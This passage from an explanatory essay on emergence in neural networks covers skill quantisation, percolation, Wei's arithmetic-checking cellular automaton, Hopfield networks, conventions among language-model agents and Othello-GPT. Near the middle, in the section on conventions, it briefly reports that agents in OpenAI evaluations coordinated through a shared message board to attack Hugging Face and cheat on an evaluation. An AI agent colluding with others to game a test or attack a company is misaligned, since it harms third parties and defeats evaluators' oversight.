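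Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 problems like the one with input bits and rows, making some much more common than others. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss across problems followed a smooth power law. This confirms that the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure, but it doesn't establish that language has that structure.

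The evidence from real language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured Pythia models' loss on each of about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it fell at several. They suggest that several skills contribute to most predictions. They also admit that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation, and that some sharp drops could be noise because they had only one training run per size.

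They also tried to find the skills automatically, by grouping predictions that would push the model's parameters in similar directions during training. In one group, the predictions all continued number sequences. If the theory is right, group sizes should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

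### A definition that requires a learned structure

If networks acquire thousands of small skills suddenly, most of what they learn would be emergent under a definition based on suddenness. Lubana and colleagues propose a narrower definition with three conditions. Performance on a task that needs the capability must improve nonlinearly as data, computation or parameters increase. Performance on several tasks must improve this way at the same time. The network must also learn some structure in the process that generated the data, and the capability must improve as the network learns that structure.

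This brings "emergence" closer to its use in physics. A measure of how well the network has learned the structure serves as an order parameter, as magnetisation does for iron. Induction heads fit the definition fairly well, since one mechanism improves many kinds of prediction at once. Learning a single row of the table of bits does not fit it, because that improves only one output.

The requirement of nonlinear improvement excludes very little, since almost every learning curve bends somewhere. What counts as emergent therefore depends mostly on the other two conditions. But Lubana and colleagues deliberately leave "structure" informal, and nobody has a list of the structures behind ordinary web text, so the definition is much easier to apply to artificial data.

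They therefore invented a language with a grammar, 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. Any property in a class could describe any noun in that class, but each noun appeared in training with only 15 per cent of those properties. A small transformer learned to write sentences, unscramble them, and write sentences containing given words. It trained on newly generated sentences at every step.

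Within about 100 training steps, the network started to write grammatical sentences and put more words in the right place when unscrambling sentences. At around 1,000 steps, it went from almost never to almost always combining verbs with suitable subjects and objects. Soon afterwards, its scores on unscrambling and on using given words rose suddenly. Scores that gave partial credit also changed sharply, so exact-match scoring did not create the jumps.

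The network took longer to learn descriptions. At first, it chose a suitable property only slightly more often than the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes. Its score began to climb at around 10,000 steps and eventually reached 30 to 35 per cent. Lubana and colleagues calculated that a network that only remembered the pairs it had seen could have reached at most 20 per cent by that point. They conclude that the actual network had begun to infer which other pairs were valid.

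These results fit the definition because the structures appear first and several tasks improve shortly afterwards. But timing is still the only evidence that the two are linked. Baherwani and colleagues gave networks attention patterns early to see whether an ability would come early too, but nobody did the same with the grammar and unscrambling.

### When scattered facts connect

Suppose the training text mentions that a man walks, that a man is stoic and that a lawyer walks, but never that a lawyer is stoic. A network could still infer that a lawyer might be stoic, because lawyers and men share a property. These pairs can be drawn as a bipartite graph, with nouns on one side, properties on the other and a line for each pair in the text. "Lawyer" connects to "stoic" through "walks" and "man".

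With only a few lines, the graph consists of small fragments and allows few such inferences. As lines accumulate, the fragments join, and beyond a certain density one cluster contains a large share of the graph. Physicists call this change percolation. Lubana and colleagues propose that the network starts to infer unseen descriptions at this point.

Suppose the graph has n nouns and m properties, and each possible line between a noun and a property exists with probability p. A noun then connects to about mp properties, and each of those connects to about np other nouns, so going across the graph and back multiplies the number of nouns reached by about nmp². The chain dies out if this number is below 1, but above 1 it keeps growing until it covers a large part of the graph. The threshold is therefore where nmp² = 1, or p = 1/√(nm).

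In the invented language, each class has 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, which gives 162,000 possible pairs. The threshold is about 0.25 per cent of these, or about 400 pairs. At that density, each noun connects to about 4.5 properties and each property leads to about 0.22 other nouns. The product of these two numbers is about 1.

Above the threshold, the largest cluster grows from zero in proportion to the extra density, so the theory predicts a bend in the curve rather than a jump. This agrees with the gradual improvement in descriptions, although many people would not call such a curve emergent.

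There are nm possible pairs, so the number of lines at the threshold is nm × 1/√(nm), or √(nm). If the network sees new pairs at a steady rate, the bend should come later in proportion to the square root of the number of properties. Lubana and colleagues tested this with languages that had between 14,800 and 38,800 properties:

| Ability | Power of the number of properties that fits the timing | Implied delay from the smallest language to the largest |
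|---|---|---|
| Choosing suitable descriptions | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| Matching verbs with subjects and objects | 0 | None |
| Unscrambling descriptions, 900 nouns | 1.5 | 4.2 times |
| Unscrambling descriptions, 1,800 nouns | About 2 | 6.9 times |

The result for descriptions matches the prediction. Verbs don't depend on the descriptive properties, so they should not have shifted, and they didn't. But Lubana and colleagues cannot explain the result for unscrambling. They also judged the fits by whether rescaled curves lined up, over a range in which the number of properties grew by a factor of only 2.6.

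The timing is also a problem. The whole language reaches its threshold at about 4,000 pairs. The network saw roughly 32 descriptive sentences per step, so it would have seen that many pairs within about 130 steps, yet the bend came at around 10,000 steps. Perhaps the network has to see a pair several times before it counts. If it has to see each pair four times, as Lubana and colleagues assume in a separate estimate, a rough calculation puts the threshold at about 7,000 steps. But the delay would then grow almost in proportion to the number of properties, and would no longer match the square root.

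Gokhale had earlier used percolation to explain grokking. Here the points are algorithms that a network could adopt, and the lines are changes from one to another that the training data make possible. With too few examples, no path leads from memorising to the general method. Above the critical number of examples, the time to grokking should be inversely proportional to the number of examples beyond that number, which agrees with published experiments. Larger networks can represent more algorithms, so new paths may also open as models grow. Gokhale's account is harder to test than the account of nouns and properties, because nobody can list the algorithms available to a network or count the connections between them.

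## Can order grow from local rules in a small network?

Zichao Wei uses "emergence" for order that forms anew each time a trained network runs, unlike induction heads, which form once, during training. This is a strict version of the self-organisation sense, with four conditions. Each part of the system must respond only to a neighbourhood of fixed size, however large the system is. Every part must follow the same rule. Nothing outside the system may synchronise distant parts or decide the order in which parts update. All parts must update simultaneously at each step.

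A system that meets these conditions is a cellular automaton, like the Game of Life. The definition doesn't include model size or test scores. The four conditions don't guarantee order, since a grid that goes blank after one step meets them all. They only restrict how order can arise, so Wei has to show separately that it does.

### Automata that learn their rule

John Conway chose the rule of the Game of Life by hand, but there are far too many possible rules to try them all. *A New Kind of Network?*, a 2026 review of neural cellular automata, counts 256 rules for a row of on-off cells in which each cell responds to itself and its two neighbours. On a grid like Conway's, where each cell responds to itself and its eight neighbours, there are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴.

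In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues chose the final pattern first, then trained a small neural network to act as the rule that would produce it. Each cell held 16 numbers instead of being just alive or dead. Every cell used the same network, which had about 8,000 parameters, to compute its next state from its own state and its neighbours'. Training started with one live cell, ran the rule for dozens of steps or more, compared the result with a target picture, and adjusted the parameters to reduce the difference.

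One target was a green lizard. According to Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* (2025), people could erase part of the lizard with a mouse and watch it grow back. Mordvintsev sometimes got this regeneration without training for it. At other times he damaged the pattern during training and adjusted the rule until it recovered. One automaton he trained to withstand damage to its eyes grew a third eye.

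Neural cellular automata can also classify things. In *Self-classifying MNIST Digits*, every pixel of a handwritten digit is a cell that exchanges information only with its immediate neighbours, and the cells all have to reach the same label for the digit they form. Wei's grid does something similar with arithmetic expressions.

### A grid that checks arithmetic

The grid has to classify a sequence of symbols as a legal or illegal expression. The sequence can contain five tokens: n (any number), +, ×, and the two brackets. For example, "n + n × n" is legal and "n + × n" is not.

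The CKY algorithm, named after Cocke, Kasami and Younger, solves this problem without errors. It fills in a chart with one cell for every stretch of the sequence. This is the chart for "n + n":

| | Ends at token 1 | Ends at token 2 | Ends at token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starts at token 1** | "n": expression | "n +": nothing | "n + n": expression |
| **Starts at token 2** | | "+": plus sign | "+ n": second half of a sum |
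| **Starts at token 3** | | | "n": expression |

The algorithm processes single tokens first, then stretches of two, then all three. The top-right cell covers the whole sequence, so the algorithm tries both ways of cutting it in two. Cutting after the first token gives an expression followed by the second half of a sum, which the grammar allows, so the whole sequence is legal.

Wei's grid has the same layout. For a sequence of L tokens, it has L rows and L columns, and the cell in row i and column j receives tokens i and j at every step. Each cell's state is two numbers between 0 and 1, both starting at zero. Each update draws on a small, fixed block of five cells by five, because the rule applies two three-by-three filters in succession. Wei describes the neighbourhood as three by three, which is the size of a single filter.

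Training compares only one number in the grid's top-right cell with a target, which is 1 if the sequence is legal and 0 if it isn't. For a sequence of 12 tokens, the other 287 numbers have no target. Wei trained the grid for about 2,000 steps, with 64 sequences per step and at most 12 tokens per sequence. Half the sequences were legal. The others were random strings or had mismatched brackets, doubled operators or missing operators.

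After training, the grid classified every sequence of up to 12 tokens correctly. Wei then tested it on longer ones, with 100 legal and 100 illegal sequences at each length, and it made no mistakes even at 1,000 tokens. During each run, an ordered pattern spread from the cells for short stretches towards the corner of the grid. Wei calls the pattern Proto-CKY because it partly resembles the CKY chart.

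To measure the resemblance, Wei compared one of the two numbers in each cell with whether the chart marks that stretch as a complete expression. The correlation was 0.71, compared with about zero before training. Wei then trained the same design on five other languages:

| Language | Variance across the grid | Correlation with the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Only a's | 0.003 | Not measured |
| a's followed by b's | 0.005 | Not measured |
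| One kind of bracket | 0.101 | 0.22 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 0.145 | 0.25 |
| Arithmetic | 0.191 | 0.71 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.204 | 0.22 |

The first two are regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory can check. Such a machine cannot check brackets nested to arbitrary depth, because it can count only a limited number of open brackets. Wei takes the table as evidence that the pattern appears only when a task needs hierarchical analysis.

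Wei trained the arithmetic grid with ten random seeds, and the pattern appeared every time. Nine of the ten grids made no mistakes on sequences of 500 tokens, and the other scored 93.3 per cent. The correlation with the chart averaged 0.60, so the main result of 0.71 was above average.

### No threshold of size

Wei also tested the rule at four sizes, from 1,210 to 74,178 parameters, with one run per size. All four scored 100 per cent on sequences of 500 tokens, so there is no sign of a threshold in this range. A small enough rule would presumably fail.

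Transformers did show a threshold on the same task. Versions with 9,121, 23,057 and 58,401 parameters learned the short sequences but were close to guessing at 50 tokens. A version with 165,953 parameters made no mistakes up to 1,000 tokens. Most of its attention went to a few tokens near the start of the sequence and did not follow the layout of the chart.

Wei calls this jump a "capability phase transition", although the same paper rejects the popular definition of emergence as a jump with scale. If the jump holds up over more seeds, the transformer would meet the scaling definition of emergence and the cellular automaton would meet the self-organisation definition, even though both give the same answers on the same task.

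### Long expressions are not hard ones

The test at 1,000 tokens is easier than it sounds because all its legal sequences are flat, meaning they have no nested brackets. A flat expression such as "n + n × n + n" alternates between numbers and operators, which a machine with a handful of states can check at any length. Flat expressions form a regular language, so a perfect score does not show that the grid can do anything a finite-state machine cannot.

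The smallest grid's results support this reading. It scored 97.4 per cent on sequences of up to 12 tokens and 100 per cent at 500 tokens, which makes sense if the short sequences included some harder ones with brackets.

The main grid fails on nested expressions, which are the real test of grammar. It can handle one pair of brackets but not two, as in "((n))". Wei attributes this to the training data, which contained few nested expressions, and there is good evidence for this. When about 30 per cent of the training examples had brackets nested two to four deep, the same design handled simple nesting up to ten deep and longer nested expressions up to seven deep. These depths exceed those in the training examples, so the grid had not merely learned to count to four. However, it got worse at long expressions, and no single set of parameters did well at both nesting and length.

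Wei also argues that a physical system should not have to be perfect, since people understand grammar and still get lost in sentences with three levels of nesting. That standard is fair, but Wei had used a stricter one two months earlier. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) argued that for a rule without exceptions, any accuracy below 100 per cent proves that a model has not learned the rule at all. By that earlier standard, neither version of the grid has learned the grammar of arithmetic.

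### How much do the cells owe to their neighbours?

Every cell receives its two tokens directly, so the corner cell receives both token 1 and token 1,000 at the first step. The designer also supplied the chart's layout by giving each pair of tokens its own cell.

This makes the correlation with the chart hard to interpret. In a legal expression without brackets, any stretch that starts and ends with a number is itself an expression. A cell that receives a number from its row and a number from its column could therefore match the chart without any information from its neighbours. Most of the legal training expressions had no brackets, so much of the 0.71 correlation could have arisen this way. Wei also found that the half of the grid below the diagonal, which the chart leaves empty, mirrored the half above it. This would also be expected if each cell's state depended mainly on its pair of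 tokens.

The comparison with regular languages has a related problem. Wei measured the variance on legal sequences, so in the language that consists only of a's, every cell receives the same two tokens and a flat grid is unsurprising. The language of a's followed by b's is a better control because its cells receive different pairs, and its grid still stayed flat. Testing arithmetic without nesting on its own would be better still, because it is regular but has a varied set of tokens.

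In Wei's favour, the two end tokens alone cannot determine the final answer. "n + + n" starts and ends with a number but is illegal, and the corner cell can only receive that information through the cells around it. The number of steps needed also grew almost in proportion to the sequence's length, as one would expect if information had to cross the grid from cell to cell.

Wei tested this dependence by interfering with the grid while it ran:

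| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add strong random noise once | 100% |
| Reset every cell to zero once | 100% |
| Shuffle the cells' states once | 100% |
| Shuffle the cells' states at every step | 54% |
| Freeze a random 30% of cells | 98.7% |
| Freeze a random 70% of cells | 84.7% |
| Freeze the half of the grid that matches the chart | 85.3% |
| Freeze the other half | 100% |

Constant shuffling brought accuracy close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and 76 per cent of runs never settled. The cells therefore need the right neighbours. But accuracy was still 85 per cent when the half of the grid containing the chart was frozen, so most of the answers did not depend on the pattern that Wei compares to CKY.

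Wei emphasizes that the pattern recovers from damage, and compares it to a crystal that re-forms after melting. Recovery from a reset is unsurprising, since every run begins at zero and the tokens arrive again at the next step. Recovery from noise is better evidence, because the noise was as large as the range of values a cell can have, and the grid could have settled into a different pattern or none. Even so, the grid has an easier task than the lizard, whose cells receive no outside information about what to rebuild.

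Wei's earlier paper gives the clearest demonstration of local communication. It describes a single row of cells, one per digit, that adds two binary numbers with only 99 parameters. Wei trained it on 16-digit numbers, and it then correctly added million-digit numbers. Adding 1 to a number made of a million 1s took 1,000,001 steps because the carry had to pass through every cell. Random numbers of the same length took 22 steps because their carries travel only a short distance.

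But Wei had trained that network on its local rule directly, by giving it the correct next state for each cell. The result is impressive engineering, and anyone who has added numbers on paper can understand how a carry travels along a row. The arithmetic grid is the more interesting case of emergence because nobody specified what its cells should do at each step.

### Does training count as outside direction?

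Each cell follows a local rule, but the training program uses information from the whole network to find that rule. It calculates how every parameter contributed, through all the cells and steps, to the error in the corner cell's answer, then adjusts the shared rule. Training does this for about 128,000 labelled sequences, so "spontaneous" seems an odd word for the resulting pattern.

A defender of Wei can separate how a system gets its rule from how it runs. Evolution selected the genes that guide an embryo, and biologists still say that the embryo's cells organise themselves. Likewise, nothing outside the grid directs its cells once training is over. Ken Stanley, an AI researcher quoted by Quanta Magazine, points out, however, that evolution has no target, whereas somebody chose the lizard in advance. But this difference concerns the origin of the rule, and the definition could reasonably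 be limited to what happens when the rule runs.

Wei goes further and attributes the grid's pattern to emergence but the transformer's attention to learning, because training shapes the transformer's weights directly. This contrast fails because training shapes the grid's weights directly too, and the transformer also computes new attention patterns for each input without anyone having specified them. The two networks actually differ in that the grid's cells have only local connections and share one rule at every step.

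### A clock is a form of coordination

Wei's third condition rules out global synchronisation, but the fourth requires every cell to update at the same moment, so something has to synchronise them. *Timing matters* (2010), a paper on how cellular automata update, compares this arrangement to a marching band and says it implies an external clock.

The timing of updates can change the result. In one model, neighbours either cooperated or defected, and stable patterns of both kinds formed as long as everyone updated at the same time. When the updates were no longer simultaneous, the patterns broke down and everyone soon defected. *An Experimental Study of Robustness to Asynchronism for Elementary Cellular Automata* found that changing the timing greatly altered some simple automata but left others unaffected.

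One can reply that a clock cannot be the source of the pattern, because it gives every cell the same signal whether or not the expression is legal. An asynchronous automaton with a more elaborate rule can also reproduce any synchronous one exactly. These points defend the grid well, but they don't justify the fourth condition, because if the clock doesn't matter, there is no reason for a definition of emergence to require one.

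The condition also has the awkward consequence that the lizard would fail Wei's definition because it depends less on outside coordination than Wei's own grid does. Mordvintsev's cells update at random, and *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) explains that this forces the rule to work without a global clock. Running the trained grid with random updates would show whether its pattern needs the clock.

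### Hopfield's network fails the test

Hopfield's 1982 memory network remains a standard example of emergence. In *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025) present such networks as model examples of systems whose function emerges from many parts working together.

Each neuron in the network is on or off, and each pair of neurons has a connection with its own weight. Storing a memory adds 1 to the weight between two neurons if their states match in that memory and subtracts 1 if they differ. When the network runs, neurons update one at a time in random order. A neuron adds up the weights of its connections to the neurons that are on, then switches on if the total is positive and off if it is negative.

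Suppose four neurons store the memory on, on, off, off, and the network starts from on, off, off, off. The second neuron gets +1 from the first, so it switches on and completes the memory. The third and fourth get −1 from the first and stay off. If the weight between any two neurons is the same in both directions, every switch lowers a quantity that Hopfield calls the energy. The energy cannot fall forever, so the network must eventually stop changing.

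This network breaks three of Wei's four conditions:

| System | Local connections | One shared rule | No outside coordination | Simultaneous updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei's grid | Yes, but tokens arrive directly | Yes | Yes, except for the clock | Yes |
| Mordvintsev's lizard | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hopfield's network | No, all neurons connect | No, each pair has its own weight | Yes | No |
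| Transformer | No, attention covers all earlier tokens | Only within a layer | No, layers run in a fixed order | Only within a layer |

Hopfield left out a global clock because signals in the brain take varying times to arrive and there was no evidence of global synchrony there. He considered a collective ability biologically interesting mainly if it could exist without synchrony, which is nearly the opposite of Wei's fourth condition.

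Hopfield's network also produced order when it had no stored memories. He tried 30 neurons with random weights, which had about a billion possible starting states. In 50 trials with one set of weights, the network always ended in one of the same two or three ways. Wei could object that the network does not really organise itself when somebody has written memories into the weights, but nobody put in the order that arose from random weights. That order also arose without local connections or a common rule.

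A better answer is to treat the four conditions as sufficient but not necessary. They would then pick out especially clear cases, in which any order could only have come from local interaction. Hopfield's network would be a less clear case. But Wei doesn't stick to this reading, and argues that the transformer's attention isn't emergent because it breaks the conditions. If the conditions are necessary, a language model's design alone rules out emergent abilities, and nobody needs to examine the model.

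### Conventions among language models

Groups of language models can agree on a name without anyone coordinating them. An experiment showed this using the naming game, which Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues have studied since 2006. Two agents meet at random, each proposes a name for the same thing, and both remember what happened. Eventually the group settles on one name. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, recalls that the change from disorder to agreement got sharper as the simulated group grew, much as a phase transition does in a larger piece of matter. In 2015, Baronchelli and Damon Centola got similar results with people, who earned money when they gave a face the same name as their partner. Groups in which anyone could meet anyone agreed on a single name, while groups with more restricted contacts could keep several local ones.

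Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced the people with copies of a language model. In the main experiment, 24 copies played in pairs, each choosing one of ten letters. If the two letters matched, each copy gained 100 points; otherwise, each lost 50. Each copy could see the results of its last five games but was not told in its prompt that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, every copy was using the same letter by about the 15th round. The fourth, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 took about the same number of rounds as groups of 24.

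Copies of one model might agree only because they have the same preferences. This did happen when the whole alphabet was available, because nearly every copy chose "A" from the start. But when the list had ten letters without "A", two of the models showed no significant preference on their first move, and their groups still converged. The original naming game, which uses very simple agents, also reproduced the overall course of the agreement. Local interactions are therefore enough to explain it, without the sophistication of language models.

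Ashery and colleagues used only two letters, Q and M, to find out how a group can have a bias that its members seem to lack. On their first move, copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from half. By the third move, they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time, and later games strengthened the preference.

The bias came from the way the model reacted to its history. A copy that had failed twice, once with each letter, went back to its first choice 85 per cent of the time if that was M, but only 45 per cent if it was Q. So the individual model did treat the letters differently, and was "unbiased" only on its first move, when its memory was empty. The result is still a good example of weak emergence, but it does not show that the whole has a preference with no source in the parts.

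Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers added copies that always used the other one. The number needed to switch the whole group varied widely. In one group of 48 copies of Llama 3, a single such copy was enough to overturn the weaker convention. With Llama 2, it could take 67 per cent of the group. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any added copies.

These groups would fail Wei's test, because any two members can meet and the pairs play at different times. They fit the broader sense of self-organisation, since the program that picks the pairs plays no part in choosing which letter wins. Adding agents is also "more" in Anderson's sense, and Baronchelli describes later work in which changing the size of a group strengthened, created or reversed a bias.

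Conventions have since appeared outside naming games. In a 2026 experiment called Emergence World, eight small groups of AI agents interacted for days or weeks, and some groups developed their own expressions. One group called independent reviewers "cold hands". The experimenters ran each group only once, so it is unclear how often this would recur.

Agents in a set of OpenAI evaluations found a shared message board and developed rules for using it, including words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" that other agents obeyed. Some of them used the board to organise an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, to try to cheat on an evaluation. Baronchelli does not think the conventions caused the attack, but they helped the agents work together once it had begun. Unlike in the naming game, every agent on a message board can read the same messages, so a rule can spread to the whole group from a single post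 rather than through many separate encounters.

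## What do complex-systems scientists require before they speak of emergence?

Before they speak of emergence, complex-systems scientists mostly look for a simpler description of the system, in which a few new variables let one predict what it will do next while ignoring the parts. It isn't enough for them that a whole does something its parts cannot do, or that a pattern forms without outside direction.

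Fluids are the standard example. A glass of water contains nearly 10²⁵ molecules, and predicting its flow from them would require the position and momentum of every one. An engineer designing a water pipe uses only a few bulk quantities, such as density, pressure and velocity. Replacing the details with such summaries is called coarse-graining, and the laws that connect the summaries form an effective theory. The bulk quantities "screen off" the molecules, meaning that once the engineer knows the pressure and velocity throughout the pipe, learning where one molecule is would not improve the forecast. Not every summary works. Sorting the molecules into two equal groups at random would also leave fewer variables, but those variables would not predict the flow.

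Emergence in this sense can be gradual. In a region of gas that holds 100 molecules on average, the density fluctuates by about 10 per cent. With a trillion molecules, it fluctuates by about one part in a million. The bulk description becomes more reliable as the number of molecules grows, but there is no particular number at which a fluid appears.

People can also use an effective theory before they can derive it. As McKenzie points out, physicists understood thermodynamics before they understood atoms. In principle, researchers could likewise find simple laws for a neural network without first explaining every parameter.

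### Five conditions

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre, apply this standard to language models. They require at least a coarse-graining that shortens the description of a system and still predicts its behaviour. For a language model, researchers would have to identify variables inside the network that explain an ability without listing the parameters and activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a text).

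They add five conditions and use the word "emergence" when "at least some" of them hold:

| Condition | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organisation with a simple description | Molecules forming a fluid |
| Criticality | A rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces an organisation that needs a new description | Iron becoming magnetic |
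| Compression | The system forms a compressed representation and uses it to work better | A game player remembering the position instead of every move |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" of building blocks for encoding regularities | A vision system building images out of edges |
| Generalisation | Abilities from one task work on different tasks | Brain maps of physical space that also handle non-spatial information |

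Only criticality involves speed. A model that learned addition gradually could therefore qualify, while a model whose score jumped might not.

### Why good answers are not enough

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two sources of order. In physics and chemistry, simple parts following simple rules produce complicated behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed, although nobody designed silicon and oxygen atoms to do that. Organisms, brains and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which take in a great deal of structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters individually, so complicated behaviour may simply reflect complicated training data.

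For this reason, they argue, outward behaviour alone cannot establish emergence in a trained system. They compare a sudden improvement to a program that does nothing useful until the programmer adds the final loop. Its performance then jumps from zero to perfect, but the program has not reorganised itself. They also object to comparing scale with temperature, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" can mean billions of interdependent parameters, a vast collection of human writing, or both.

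They go too far when they add that we would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. Their own examples of knowledge-in emergence include the flocking of birds, which evolution shaped, and Hopfield's memory network, whose connections someone sets to store particular memories. They therefore count Hopfield's network as emergent, although it fails Zichao Wei's test. Their argument works better as a demand for evidence. In a flock, each bird keeps its distance, matches its neighbours' direction and stays close to the group, and together these habits let the flock avoid obstacles. Researchers can describe both levels and explain how the birds' habits produce the flock's behaviour. With language models, they know the lower-level arithmetic but have rarely identified the higher-level variables.

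### Double descent and the weights behind it

Double descent is a pattern in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the model gets larger. The error peaks near the size at which the model can barely fit all its training examples. For example, if the formula for a curve has ten adjustable coefficients, only one curve passes through ten noisy points, and it may swing wildly between them. With a hundred coefficients, countless curves pass through the points, and common fitting methods pick one with small coefficients, which often swings less.

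Some researchers have proposed double descent as an example of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues reject this because ordinary linear and polynomial regression show the same pattern under suitable conditions. Statisticians can explain the pattern by how they measure a model's complexity and how well the training examples represent the test data, without supposing that anything has reorganised.

Krakauer and colleagues find unpublished work by Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard more persuasive. It concerns a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. The spectrum of the network's weights lists how much they vary along each of many independent directions, from most to least. At the peak of the double descent, this spectrum changed from an exponential decay to a power law. Krakauer and colleagues count this as an emergent capability because a new internal organisation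 appeared together with better performance.

This is the right kind of evidence, because nobody could have found the reorganisation from test scores. But the new organisation may not have a simpler description. If each direction has half the variation of the one before, the first ten directions contain 99.9 per cent of the total. If there are 1,000 directions and the variation falls as 1/k, the first ten contain only 39 per cent. A change from an exponential to a power law can therefore increase the number of variables needed to describe the weights. The case for emergence rests on the abruptness of the change and on the new building blocks, and much less on compression.

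### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight grid. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of the squares played, without the rules or any information about which squares were next to each other.

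Training reduced the share of the model's first-choice moves that were illegal from 93 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a model trained without any of the games that began with one particular opening, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

The position on the board is a good coarse-graining of an Othello game. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and anyone who knows the position and whose turn it is can work out the legal moves without knowing the earlier ones. Li and colleagues tested whether the model had learned to represent the position. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the state of each square from the model's activations. In the best layer, the probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained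 model.

A simpler, linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, was wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the earlier probes were trained to label discs as black or white, while the model encoded each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe trained with those labels could recover the board position. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game and report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with very similar internal features.

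A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. The model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the edited board. They had to repeat the edit in successive layers, because the later layers also used unedited information about the game.

Krakauer and colleagues treat Othello-GPT as a possible case of emergence through compression. They note that this case involves no comparison of model sizes, so it differs from what Jason Wei and colleagues meant by emergence. They call the evidence that the internal board causes the model's predictions "only weak", which seems harsh because the editing experiments tested exactly that.

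Their other doubt is more serious. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that the network works out the board using many separate rules, each for a small area. One rule was roughly "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent". This rule is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct the error. Some neurons responded mainly to how many moves the players had made, which helps because corner squares are rarely playable early on. Lin and colleagues also counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and individual neurons in just three layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly.

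The phrase "world model" suggests a compact model rather than a collection of special cases. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network had also learned a short general method, and they suspected that its 25 million parameters gave it room to store far more rules than the game requires. Readers of their report replied that the network's design may make special cases hard to avoid. Working out the board move by move can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers. Even a short program for checking legal moves would look like many local checks if a computer ran all its steps at once.

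The objection is about how the network calculates the board, which could still be a useful variable once calculated. The state of a few dozen squares could predict the model's moves very well even if the network used thousands of clumsy rules to calculate it. Fluid dynamics is likewise useful even though molecular collisions are messy. The case that Othello-GPT's behaviour has a coarse-grained description is therefore good, and much stronger than the case that the model learned Othello as a compact set of rules.

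### Doing more with less

Krakauer and colleagues care about economy because they use it to define intelligence. They separate emergent capabilities, which language models may have, from emergent intelligence, which they think nobody has shown in these models. Emergent intelligence means solving a broad range of problems with a few compact, easily adapted ideas. Their example is the inverse square law, whose form physicists reuse for gravity, electric charge, light and sound. A calculator has many efficient methods but cannot turn one into another. In their view, a great mathematician does "more with less", whereas language models rely on additional parameters, data and energy to do more.

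Krakauer and colleagues also point to how quickly people learn from instructions. In an experiment on learning associations between symbols, both monkeys and people developed a particular pattern of brain activity through trial and error. Verbal instructions produced the same pattern in people within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated this kind of emergence in a language model.

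This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Krakauer and colleagues judge a model's economy by its parameters and energy use, but they judge human economy by the few sentences needed to explain an idea, even though a person's brain also has an enormous number of connections. People can explain a new task to a language model in a few sentences too. Researchers could test whether those instructions also produce a compact new pattern inside the network.

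Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had conclusively shown that language models' abilities went beyond memorised material and shortcuts. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They could not have memorised proofs that nobody had yet found, so these results are strong evidence of generalisation, the fifth condition.

Proofs produced by AI systems do not settle the claim about emergent intelligence, because that claim is about how efficiently a system solves problems, not whether it solves them. A system that tried a million approaches could produce the same proof as one that needed a single good idea. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how many attempts each system made, how much computation it used, and whether it could reuse the idea on a different problem. Krakauer and colleagues expect brute force to be extremely useful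 on some problems, so anyone who mainly wants to know what AI can achieve will learn little from their definition of intelligence.

### Scoring a description in bits

In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a way to quantify a description's economy, using a measure called effective information. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) explains how a coarse description can score higher on this measure than a complete one.

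*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, gives an example with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to each of those three states with a probability of one third. Once in state 4, it stays there. Effective information measures, in bits, how much the current state reveals about the next one. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

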